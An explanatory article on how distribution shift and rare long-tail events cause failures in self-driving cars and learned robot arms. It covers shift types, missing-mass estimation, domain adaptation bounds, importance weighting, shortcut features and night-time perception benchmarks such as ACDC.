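# Rare-scenario and distribution-shift failures in deployed self-driving cars and robot manipulators

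## Training distribution, distribution shift and the long tail

Self-driving cars and robot manipulators (arms that grasp and move objects) get much of their behaviour from machine learning. Engineers collect recordings from cameras and other sensors, label them with the correct answers, and adjust a model until its outputs match those answers. The model's training distribution is the range of situations in the recordings and how often each occurs. For example, a car's training recordings might come mostly from dry daylight, and an arm's might come from six months at one laboratory bench.

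Both machines then operate in places that nobody recorded. Conditions there may differ broadly from those in the recordings, which is a distribution shift, or they may be familiar except for one odd event. The long tail is the many kinds of odd event that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data in a way that may make the model unreliable, although *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that the field has never agreed on a precise definition.

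### Cars and arms

Traditional self-driving software turns sensor readings into steering and speed through a series of modules. Perception finds the road, vehicles and people, prediction estimates where the vehicles and people will go in the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path. Engineers can read each module's output, so after a mistake they can check whether the car missed a cyclist or detected the cyclist but predicted the wrong path.

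An end-to-end system uses one network to turn raw sensor data into driving actions. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a driving dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, explains that this design is appealing because it is simpler, scales well and needs fewer human labels for the intermediate steps. However, engineers lose the readable description that those steps would provide.

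Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies building end-to-end systems. The parts of Waymo's system exchange learned numerical representations and train together, as in an end-to-end network, but according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) they also produce explicit objects and road layouts, and a separate onboard layer checks every path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a pure end-to-end design risks failures nobody can explain. Waymo is defending its own product, and Axios is right that the company's experience supports the argument but doesn't settle it.

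Learned robot manipulation is more often end-to-end from the start than self-driving is. A robot's policy, the function that turns what it senses into its next action, is usually trained from demonstrations. A person steers the arm through a task by remote control, perhaps a few hundred times, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands. Training then adjusts the policy until, for each recorded image, it outputs roughly the command the person gave.

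A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy built on a network pretrained on a large set of images and text. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs arm movements. The model learns something about what cups and sinks look like from pretraining, but it has to learn how to close a gripper around a wet handle mostly from robot recordings, which are far scarcer. Its training distribution is therefore, in effect, much narrower for movement than for images and text.

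### Outputs and scores

Most perception models are detectors or segmentation models. A detector draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence value. A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, pavement, person or sky, to every pixel.

The standard score for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, take the pixels where prediction and truth agree and divide by all the pixels that either of them gives to that class:

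IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels the model correctly assigned to the class, FP is the number it wrongly assigned to the class, and FN is the number of pixels of that class it missed. Suppose a test image has 1,000 pixels, of which 950 are road and 50 are a pedestrian. The model finds 20 of the pedestrian pixels, labels the other 30 as road, and makes no other mistakes. The pedestrian IoU is 20 / (20 + 0 + 30) = 0.40. The road IoU is 950 / (950 + 30 + 0) = 0.97. The mIoU is the average of the two, about 0.68, although the model labelled 97% of the pixels correctly. In practice, evaluators add up the counts over the whole test set before dividing.

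Detectors get a different score, mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps a true box enough, often with an IoU of at least 0.5. The evaluator goes through the boxes from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over the classes. Some benchmarks also average over several overlap thresholds.

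A robot arm's performance is usually reported as its task success rate, which is successes divided by attempts. An arm that folds a towel in 14 of 20 trials has a success rate of 70%.

Evaluators can score an object detector on recorded data because the boxes it draws do not change the next image. When a policy folds a towel, however, each action changes what the robot encounters next. A closed-loop test includes these effects, either on the real machine or in a simulator that responds to the policy's actions. An open-loop test compares the policy's proposed actions with a recording that those actions cannot change. Waymo likens this to stepping into a video replay where the traffic does not react to you.

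Open-loop scores can greatly overstate how well a policy drives. Xu and colleagues report that some researchers scored well on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, by simply extending the car's past motion, without using any camera images. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) compares the most common open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and an expert's path, with closed-loop driving scores in simulation. The correlation was −0.45, where a perfect substitute would give −1. The paper's own measure, which accepts several reasonable manoeuvres, reached 0.59 out of a possible 1, so it is a better substitute but still a loose one.

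### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for the input and y for the right answer. The probability of meeting a particular pair splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

The standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which of these factors moves.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of correct outputs for a given input, p(y | x), does not. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Pedestrians look different in the night images but should still be labelled as pedestrians, and the model's accuracy usually drops. Their manipulation example is a pan on a sofa. A robot arm that learned to recognise pans in kitchens may have relied on the surrounding kitchen to identify them.

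Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, created this shift deliberately by splitting BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving images, by time of day. Day was the source domain, which has labelled training data, and night was the target domain, where the model must work. Xu trained a detector on 40,000 day images, then on mixtures with a growing share of night images, up to half, and measured mean average precision (mAP) on night images alone.

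In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. This happens when a car moves to a city with many more cyclists who look like those in its training data, or when a dish-sorting arm moves from a canteen where one item in twenty is glass to a bar where most are. Suppose a cyclist is four times as likely as a pedestrian to produce a certain blurred silhouette, and there is nothing else on the street. If cyclists are 1 in 100 of the people there, the silhouette is a cyclist with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.99), or about 4%. If they are 1 in 10, the probability is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. A detector trained where cyclists are scarce learns the 4% figure, so in the new city it will be far too confident that such shapes are pedestrians.

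Concept shift changes p(y | x), so the same input has a different correct output. Some US states require drivers to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk and others require them only to yield, so the correct action can differ between states even when the camera image is identical. Similarly, a tidying robot that moves from a town that recycles yoghurt pots to one that does not must put the same pot in a different bin.

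A change of concept is the hardest of the three shifts to handle. If p(x) stays the same, the inputs have the same distribution before and after the change, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) explains, so a monitor that looks only at inputs cannot detect it. No model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the link between inputs and answers, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that the model must go through a later phase of learning, possibly with new labelled examples. Sometimes an easier fix is to supply missing information. The crosswalk rule looks like a change of concept only because the camera image doesn't show which state the car is in. If the planner is given the state and the rule for each state, it can determine which answer is right for a given image.

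Real changes usually fit more than one of these definitions. Nightfall changes both the light and who is on the street, so p(x) and p(y) change together. Moving a camera is arguably a concept shift for a robot arm, though most people would classify it as covariate shift. A cup in the middle of the image is now at a different place on the table, so the same image calls for a different reach. The categories are still useful because an engineer can use them to judge whether unlabelled recordings from the new conditions might be enough or whether someone has to supply new labels.

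### Why a shift is not a long-tail event

Engineers often treat shifts and rare events as one problem. A piece of notation from *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) helps to pull them apart. It writes the data as a weighted sum over kinds of situation,

p(x, y) = Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y)

where αᵢ is the share of kind i. If a company records a tenth of its driving at night and then opens an evening taxi service, one large weight has changed, and with it a large part of everything the cars meet. That is a shift. It has a name, somebody could have named it before launch, and the company can send cars out after dark and compute a score for night.

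Even when no weight changes, the sum contains a huge number of terms with weights close to zero, and any finite set of recordings will miss many of them. Sinha and colleagues note that a model may therefore predict badly on rare inputs even when the test distribution equals the training distribution. Such a long-tail failure is a single case, such as a scooter falling into the road or a mug whose handle comes off as the gripper lifts it. It may belong to a category that nobody thought to list, and a score can't be computed for a category that isn't listed.

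Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare scenarios, using hand-written rules and a language model that also reads images. The search returned 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total, or one mile in 3,000. At that rate, a fleet that drives a million miles a week would cover about 300 such miles in that time. The estimate depends on the search criteria, though. They included categories such as construction zones, debris and special vehicles, and allowed for hand-picked scenes, but a strange event that matched none of the criteria would have stayed in the discarded 99.9%.

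Looking for rare objects is a poor way to find rare driving situations. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) counts terms across existing driving datasets and finds "police officer", "ship" and "geese" among the very infrequent ones, but a ship moored beside the road doesn't require the driver to do anything. *nuReasoning* (2026) therefore includes a rare object only if the car has to respond to it, such as by braking. This test also picks out scenes where the car may need to respond even though the way ahead looks open. Waymo, for example, describes a burning vehicle that leaves drivable lanes clear, where the sensible choice may be to turn around.

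The two problems are most often conflated in the case of night driving. Wagner and colleagues count it as long-tail data because about 88% of the scenarios in nuScenes take place by day. But night is uncommon only in the dataset. In the real world it occurs daily, and a company can plan for it. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) makes a more useful distinction by classifying difficult weather and lighting as common scenarios that are hard to drive, and reserving "long-tail" for infrequent and highly varied events.

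Some cases involve both distribution shift and a rare event. For example, a police officer at a dark junction after a collision might use a torch to wave traffic through a red light. The darkness is the shift, and it degrades every image the car takes that night. The officer's gesture is the rare event, and it would be rare even at noon. If the perception model is adapted to night but the planner can't handle hand signals, the car might detect the officer and still wait at the red light. A planner that handles hand signals in daylight doesn't help if the perception model misses the officer in the dark.

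### The operational design domain

Companies can restrict the conditions in which an automated vehicle operates. The set of conditions in which it is meant to operate is called its operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), which takes its definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016, mentions limits on environment, geography and time of day. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that stays within a defined area, drives only in daylight and never exceeds 25 mph.

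The limits are useful only if the car can detect when it is about to cross them. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle should detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. What a robot does when it judges that it cannot continue safely is called a fallback. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules, as the law firm Sidley summarised them, required manufacturers to describe the ODD's geography, roads, weather, lighting and other road users.

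All of those conditions can be specified in advance, so an ODD works well against distribution shift but poorly against the long tail. A company that doesn't trust its cars in fog can keep them off the road when it is foggy, but any ODD that includes freeways still exposes the cars to rare hazards such as a mattress in the lane.

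## Why a low average error hides rare failures

To train a model, engineers score how far its output is from the right answer on each recorded example. This score is the loss, and the training software adjusts the model to make the average loss small. Each example counts equally, so a kind of situation counts in proportion to how often it appears in the recordings. If αᵢ is the share of kind i, as before, and Lᵢ is the average loss on that kind, training minimises

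L = Σ αᵢ Lᵢ

Suppose that 0.1% of a car's frames show a flooded road. The model gets 60% of those frames wrong and 5% of all the others. Its average error is

0.001 × 60% + 0.999 × 5% = 0.06% + 4.995% = 5.055%

A model that handled floods as well as everything else would have an average error of 5%. Most tests would miss the difference of 0.055 percentage points. In a random sample of 10,000 frames, chance alone typically changes the measured error by about 0.2 percentage points, and only about ten frames would show a flood.

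The same arithmetic affects what the model learns. Removing every error on flooded roads would lower the average error by 0.06 percentage points, but so would cutting the error on ordinary frames from 5% to 4.94%. Training to minimize the average treats these improvements as equal, even if mistakes in floods are far more dangerous. Engineers can increase the penalty for dangerous mistakes or count rare examples several times, but they need to have recorded examples of those situations first.

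The mIoU score partly corrects this problem because it gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. But it doesn't weight conditions equally, so pedestrians in fog count only in proportion to their share of all pedestrian pixels.

Testing only on rare scenes keeps common ones from diluting the average error, but the average can still mislead. Xu and colleagues compared 19 entries on their set of rare driving scenes, using both the average distance from the recorded path and a score based on human ratings of several possible paths. The two measures were only mildly correlated. One model's average distance was among the smallest, but its human-based score was much lower than most of the others.

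### How much stays unseen

Weighting rare situations more heavily doesn't help with situations that are missing from the recordings. A company can't list these situations, but it can estimate how often its cars or robots will encounter new ones.

Suppose it logs n events and sorts them into types. The missing mass is the total probability of all the types that are not in the log, which is also the chance that the next event will be of a new type. The usual estimate is named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, whose work on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) credits as its origin:

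missing mass ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / n

If 10,000 events include 800 types that each appear once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 8%.

This works because the next event logged is of a new type exactly when it is a one-off, meaning the only event of its type among all n + 1. If the events are independent and come from the same distribution, the last one is as likely to be a one-off as any other. The chance that it is new therefore equals the expected share of one-offs among the n + 1 events. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014) give the same identity in symbols in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* and warn that independence is often unrealistic. For example, a company should count a hundred frames of one flooded street as one event, because the frames are not independent.

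The estimate also depends on how finely people divide events into types. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, note that one can always find a new type of scenario in real traffic. If a pedestrian with a different colour of umbrella counts as a new type, for example, nearly every event is new. A more useful list separates events only when the car needs to respond differently.

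How quickly the missing mass shrinks depends on how the frequencies are spread. Rank the types from most to least common and suppose that the frequency of type i is

pᵢ ≈ c i^(−a), with a > 1

After n events, the expected number of sightings of type i is npᵢ. Types for which this is well above 1 are almost certainly in the log, and types for which it is well below 1 are almost certainly missing. The changeover comes at the rank i* where npᵢ = 1, which gives i* = (cn)^(1/a). Adding up the frequencies beyond that rank gives

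missing mass ≈ Σ c i^(−a) over i > i* ≈ c (i*)^(−(a−1)) / (a−1) ∝ n^(−(a−1)/a)

Hutter (2021) derives the same result more carefully in *Learning Curve Theory*. To halve the missing mass, a company needs 2^(a/(a−1)) times as much data.

| Exponent a | Missing mass falls as | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
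| 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

The company in the example would need 40,000 events to get from 8% to 4% if a is 2, but 640,000 if a is 1.2. It can estimate a from the same log, because Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that, for tails of this kind, the number of types seen once divided by the number of distinct types approaches 1/a. If 800 of 1,600 types were seen once, the ratio is 0.5 and a is about 2, whereas if 800 of 960 were, the ratio is 0.83 and a is about 1.2.

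The missing mass falls much faster for other distributions. Hutter shows that if m types are equally common, it falls roughly as e^(−n/m), so with 1,000 types, 7,000 events would leave only about 0.1% unseen. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, doubling the data roughly halves the missing mass. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) reports that the Good-Turing estimate's relative error is reliably small for power-law tails but not for lighter, geometric ones, and proves that no estimator can keep this error small for every distribution.

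The missing mass equals the failure rate for Hutter's learner, which only memorises, so it gives the right answer for any type it has seen once and fails on every other. A real model's failure rate can differ, because the model may brake for a llama after learning about deer, or fail on a flood after seeing five of them. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) finds the same exponent for classification in a richer model of learning, but not for next-token prediction. The rule may therefore suit a detector better than a policy that predicts a sequence of actions.

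Learning from rare examples could be even slower than the table suggests. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, an opinion piece published by the driving-technology company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out that many scenes have several correct responses. A driver can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but a recording shows only one choice. Even after the model has learned that both are fine, each new recording nudges it towards the side that driver chose, which adds random noise.

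In their model, a situation of probability p contributes a learning signal proportional to pT after T training steps, while the noise grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The signal stands out from the noise only when T is at least about 1/(dp²). If d is 1,000 and p is one in a million, that takes about a billion steps, even though the situation would appear about once every million steps. For power-law tails, this squares the multipliers in the table, so halving the error takes 16 times the data at a = 2 and 4,096 times at a = 1.2. The calculation uses a network with one hidden layer and artificial data, and Mobileye is promoting its own alternative to simply collecting more recordings. The calculation gives a plausible reason for slow learning but doesn't establish those multipliers for real driving systems.

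### Whether driving has a heavy tail

A distribution has a heavy tail when rare types of event are so numerous that together they make up a substantial share of the probability. The best-known argument that driving has a heavy tail comes from Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. His *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet one unsafe surprise per million miles.

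Suppose two self-driving cars each encounter a surprise once per million miles on average. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In a billion test miles it encounters each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A billion test miles reveal only about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

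Both cars would have about 1,000 surprises during testing, so their surprise rates would look the same. A Good-Turing estimate would distinguish them by counting the kinds of surprise that occurred only once. The first car would have almost none and the second about 990, so the estimated chance that the second car's next surprise would be a new kind is 990 out of 1,000, or 99%.

Koopman chose these numbers for illustration, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. He expects a heavy tail because ordinary things can combine into rare events. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he gives the example of a person touching a pole with a stop sign on it, who may be a pedestrian waiting to cross or a road worker holding the sign. With a pedestrian, the car should stop and then proceed when the way is clear, but with a road worker it should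 wait until the worker turns the sign round. Thirty ordinary elements can form 4,060 groups of three, although most of them won't call for a special response.

If the tail is heavy, a company can't rely on driving until something goes wrong and then fixing it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards might not be economically feasible, even if the car handles every known one. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's short summary of his argument, concludes that cars also need a way to detect when they face a surprise.

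Measurements only indirectly support the idea that a low average error can hide rare failures. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict a vehicle's acceleration and the expected spread around that prediction. A power law fitted the network's errors well across datasets of human and automated driving from several countries. Errors of more than five predicted standard deviations were, on average, about 71,000 times as common as they would be under a normal distribution.

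That ratio probably overstates how unusual the driving was. A normal distribution puts about 0.000057% of cases more than five standard deviations from the mean, so a ratio of 71,000 means that about 4% of the errors were that large. No distribution can have more than 4% of its cases beyond five of its true standard deviations, so the network probably predicted too narrow a spread in at least some datasets.

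More importantly, Chen and colleagues measured how extreme vehicle movements are, not how many kinds of situation exist. Xu and colleagues searched driving logs and estimated the total size of the tail, but not how many types of situation it contains. No company appears to have published how often each type occurs, so it is reasonable to expect a heavy tail in driving, but any particular value of a is a guess.

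Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, obtains a power-law learning curve from unequal frequencies but finds that other mechanisms produce curves of the same shape. So if a driving model improves slowly with more data, its learning curve can't show whether the cause is a heavy tail of rare scenarios or something else about how it learns.

### When the domain changes

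A shift such as nightfall affects a large part of the input at once, so a count of unseen types says little about it. A different result, proved by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, limits how much worse a model can get. For a classifier h that answers yes or no, let ε_S(h) be its error in the source domain and ε_T(h) its error in the target domain. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ

The source error is what an ordinary test measures, for example the share of daytime images that the model gets wrong.

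D measures the divergence between the domains. The rate at which two models disagree may differ between day and night, and D is the largest such difference for any pair of models the engineers could have trained. Papers often write it as ½d_HΔH(S, T), where H is the set of possible models.

λ is the joint error. Among all the possible models, find the one whose day error and night error have the smallest sum. That sum is λ.

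The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. At night, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate at night is at most D higher than by day. By day, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound, with λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

Suppose a pedestrian classifier misclassifies 5% of day images. The two models whose disagreement changes most between day and night disagree on 2% of day images and 30% of night images, so D is 28%. The model with the lowest combined error misclassifies 3% of day images and 6% of night images, so λ is 9%. The classifier's night error can be as high as 5 + 28 + 9 = 42%. It may be much lower, but the 5% error by day doesn't guarantee that.

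D can be estimated without labels because it depends only on whether models agree with each other, but estimating it requires a search over every pair of models. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that this search may be hard in practice. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes a workable substitute in which another classifier is trained to tell the domains apart. If that classifier can't, the inputs from the domains are similar in the features it uses.

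Estimating λ usually requires some labelled target data, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). If λ is large, no available model works well in both domains, and source data alone can't produce a good target model. Concept shift can make λ large. For example, if two towns handle the same objects but have opposite recycling rules for 10% of them, any model that doesn't take the town as an input will have error rates in the two towns that add up to at least 10%.

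For large neural networks, the bound is often too loose to predict anything. These networks are so flexible that two of them may agree on nearly every daytime image and disagree on nearly every nighttime image. D is then close to 1, and the bound allows almost any error. The bound is more useful for explaining why a good score on the source data isn't enough.

### Importance weighting

If engineers know that the target domain has a different mix of inputs, they can try to correct for it during training. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each source example by

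w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

where p_S and p_T are the input probabilities in the source and target domains. If night makes up 10% of the recordings but 50% of the driving, each night image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and each day image gets 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. Under covariate shift, the weighted average loss on the recordings then equals, in expectation, the average loss in the target domain.

The method works only if the source contains every kind of input that the target does. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) calls the set of possible inputs and answers the support, and distinguishes changes in support from changes in frequency. If nobody recorded at night, p_S(x) is zero for night images, so the ratio has no finite value and there are no night images to weight. The training loss would still average only over day images, and a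 model could minimise it while failing at night.

With only a few examples of a condition, a weighted average can be calculated but is unreliable. Suppose 10 of 10,000 recorded images show night and half the driving will be at night. Each night image gets a weight of 500, so half the total weight belongs to those ten images. A standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 40, so the weighted average is about as noisy as one from 40 equally weighted images. If the ten all come from one well-lit street, the model still has no examples of dark ones.

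Weighting can also be less effective in deep networks. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) says that weighting works very well when a simple model, such as a linear one, is enough. But a large network can often fit all its training examples, and once the loss on each is near zero, multiplying some of those losses by five changes little. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found in small experiments that weights had their main effect early in training, and it questions their use in deep networks. *Rethinking Importance Weighting* proposes updating the weights as the network learns, but this can't create missing night images either.

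### Shortcut features

Even when the recordings contain the right objects, a model may learn to recognise them by a shortcut feature, which is a cue that predicts the answer well in training but not elsewhere. For example, it may recognise a pan by the kitchen around it.

Koopman's team found a possible example of this problem in an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The training data had apparently not included rain or construction zones, where people often wear yellow. On such data, a model could treat yellow as evidence of a road sign and make very few mistakes. If that cue misleads the model on only 0.1% of training images, dropping it can lower the average error by at most 0.1 percentage points.

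Combining recordings from many places doesn't necessarily stop a robot policy from learning shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces these shortcuts to a lack of variety within each dataset and large differences between datasets. Suppose one laboratory records only cup stacking on a white table and another records only drawer opening beside a wooden one. The policy can then identify the task from the table alone and reduce its training loss without using the instruction. If someone tells it to open a drawer beside a white table, it may try to stack cups instead. Recording both tasks at both tables would remove this shortcut, but adding more recordings of the same two set-ups would not.

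Shortcuts also make the divergence D concrete. A model that recognises people by body shape and one that relies partly on clothing colour may give the same output on almost every fair-weather image, so they score nearly the same on an ordinary test. Engineers can tell them apart only by using images where the cues conflict, such as one of a road worker in a yellow jacket.

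## What happens to a daytime perception model at night

A camera receives far less light at night, which causes many of a daytime perception model's failures. Photons reach a pixel at random, so a count that averages N typically varies by about √N, which is 1/√N of the signal. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons from a patch of road by day has noise of about 1%. With 100 photons at night the noise is 10%, and the sensor's electronics add more. If a dark coat is 5% brighter than the hedge behind it, each pixel along the coat's edge shows the difference by day, but at night the noise in a single pixel is larger than the difference. Fine texture and low kerbs disappear first, because they cover too few pixels for the model to average out the noise.

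A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. If a camera has a focal length of 3,000 pixels and a cyclist crosses 20 metres ahead at 5 metres per second, the cyclist's image moves 3,000 × 5 × 0.001 / 20 = 0.75 pixels in 1/1,000 of a second. In 1/30 of a second it moves 25 pixels, about five times the width of a tube in the bicycle's frame. That much blur erases the thin parts that identify a bicycle, though the rider's outline may remain visible. To collect *DarkDriving*, a dataset of matched day and night images, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut their camera from 10 frames per second by day to 6 at night to allow longer exposures, and drove at only about 9 mph, partly to avoid blur.

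The light is also uneven. Daylight comes from the whole sky, whereas street lamps, headlights, windows and traffic signals each light a small part of the street (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *IAF-Net*). An ordinary 8-bit image has only 256 brightness levels. If the camera exposes for the pavement, a headlight becomes a white patch whose glare can hide the pedestrian next to it, but if it exposes for the headlight, the pavement goes black. Reflections of lamps in wet tarmac can hide lane markings or look like extra vehicles. Colour fades too, because some lamps emit only a narrow range of wavelengths and noise affects the red, green and blue channels separately. A model that relied on green to recognise vegetation loses that cue.

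Some daytime cues reverse at night. The sky is usually the brightest part of a daytime image, and buildings stand out against it. At night the sky, unlit buildings and trees may all be black, leaving no visible skyline. A parked car loses the shadow beneath it, and an oncoming car may appear as little more than two lights. Darkening a daytime photograph doesn't reproduce these changes. *Sun Off, Lights On* (2024) explains that night is harder to simulate than fog or rain because light from many sources interacts with different materials in three dimensions.

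### What other sensors keep

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, and radar does the same with radio waves. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects emit. None of these sensors needs daylight, but each has weaknesses.

| Sensor | Darkness | Glare | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | Loses colour, texture and contrast | Loses detail around bright lights | Loses contrast with distance | Drops on the lens and reflections hide detail |
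| Lidar | Works normally | Headlights have little effect, but direct sun can add noise | Loses range and picks up false echoes | Loses some range, and wet roads return weaker echoes |
| Radar | Works normally | Works normally | Works almost normally | Loses some range in heavy rain |
| Thermal camera | Works normally | Headlights have little effect | Helps in light fog, much less in dense fog | Loses contrast as wet surfaces reach similar temperatures |

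Fog disrupts lidar much more than radar because lidar uses a shorter wavelength. A typical fog droplet is around ten micrometres across, several times lidar's wavelength of about one micrometre, so it scatters the laser pulse. A car radar's waves are about four millimetres long and pass the droplets almost undisturbed. Most thermal cameras use wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, close to the size of the droplets, so how much they help depends on the fog.

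No single sensor replaces the camera. Radar measures distance and speed well but gives a coarse picture, so a person beside a parked van may not show up separately from it. Lidar shows shape but not the colour of a traffic light, and a thermal camera can't read a sign whose letters are as warm as their background. Researchers working on night-time segmentation have therefore used thermal images alongside ordinary ones, as *RHRSegNet* (2024) describes.

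A system that combines sensors also needs a way to weight them. *IAF-Net* finds the road using camera images and the orientation of surfaces, which it calculates from depth measurements. It can give surface orientation more weight in darker scenes. This weighting improved the best F-score, a combination of precision and recall, by only 0.70 percentage points in a test with 40% of the training data. Depth maps from night scenes can also be noisy and incomplete.

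Radar may make a much larger difference to object detection. Wang, Yang and colleagues report an average precision on nuScenes night images of 0.134 for a camera-only detector and 0.435 for one that also uses radar, both trained on daytime data. The detectors also differ in design, so radar may not account for the whole gap.

### ACDC's tests across conditions

For years, researchers had few reliably labelled night images for measuring how much worse daytime models perform at night. Only 345 of the 10,000 images in BDD100K's segmentation set show night, and annotators labelled them the same way as clear images, which led to errors. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provided 4,006 images split almost equally among fog, night, rain and snow.

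The team drove around Switzerland for several days, recording one adverse condition at a time and keeping only the footage where that condition was intense. They then drove each route again in clear daylight and used GPS to match each original image to a new one of the same scene.

Annotators first labelled the regions they could identify with confidence, about 85% of the pixels. They then used the clear-day partner and the original video to label about half of the rest, such as a black area beside a lamp that might turn out to be pavement. The dataset marks the pixels labelled in this second stage as ambiguous, so researchers can test a model even where a person couldn't tell the answer from the image alone.

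Sakaridis and colleagues tested five versions of DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network. One was trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in clear daylight, and the other four were each trained on one of ACDC's conditions. The table gives their mIoU on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trained on | Night | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day (Cityscapes) | 25.0 | 45.7 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
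| Night | 59.2 | 58.5 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Fog | 40.7 | 68.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| Rain | 46.0 | 65.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| Snow | 38.0 | 59.2 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

The clear-day network scored 25.0 at night, about half its score in rain. Training on night images raised this to 59.2, so the images contained much more usable information than the clear-day network could extract. But 59.2 is well below the other specialised networks' scores in their own conditions, so some information was probably missing from the night images altogether.

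A higher daytime score didn't mean better performance at night. HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes but only 20.6 on ACDC's night images, where the older DeepLabv2 scored 30.1. Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that HRNet had fitted Cityscapes too closely, so they trained it on both datasets. It then scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 across ACDC's four conditions, so one network could handle both. Better networks have since appeared, and these scores are now mainly useful for comparing conditions.

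The night-trained network seems to transfer unusually well. It averaged 54.6 in fog, rain and snow, whereas the networks trained in those conditions averaged 41.6 at night. Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that learning transfers better from night to the other conditions than the reverse.

However, night images are harder even for a network trained on them, so it is fairer to compare each network with the one trained for the test condition. The difference then nearly disappears, with the night-trained network losing 16 points on average in the other conditions and the other networks losing 18 at night.

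### Which classes suffer most

An average over 19 classes hides large differences between them. The next table compares the clear-day and night-trained versions of DeepLabv3+ on night images.

| Class | IoU at night, trained on clear days | IoU at night, trained at night |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 73.0 | 94.7 |
| Car | 48.9 | 85.0 |
| Vegetation | 42.9 | 76.1 |
| Traffic sign | 23.0 | 54.4 |
| Pavement | 20.8 | 75.9 |
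| Person | 19.2 | 67.4 |
| Bicycle | 13.7 | 49.8 |
| Sky | 6.6 | 84.2 |
| Truck | 0.9 | 8.3 |

The sky score fits the idea of a reversed cue. Three other clear-day networks scored only 0.1 on sky at night, but DeepLabv3+ recovered to 84.2 after training on dark skies. Mislabelling the sky is unlikely to cause a crash, but missing a person or confusing the pavement with the road could.

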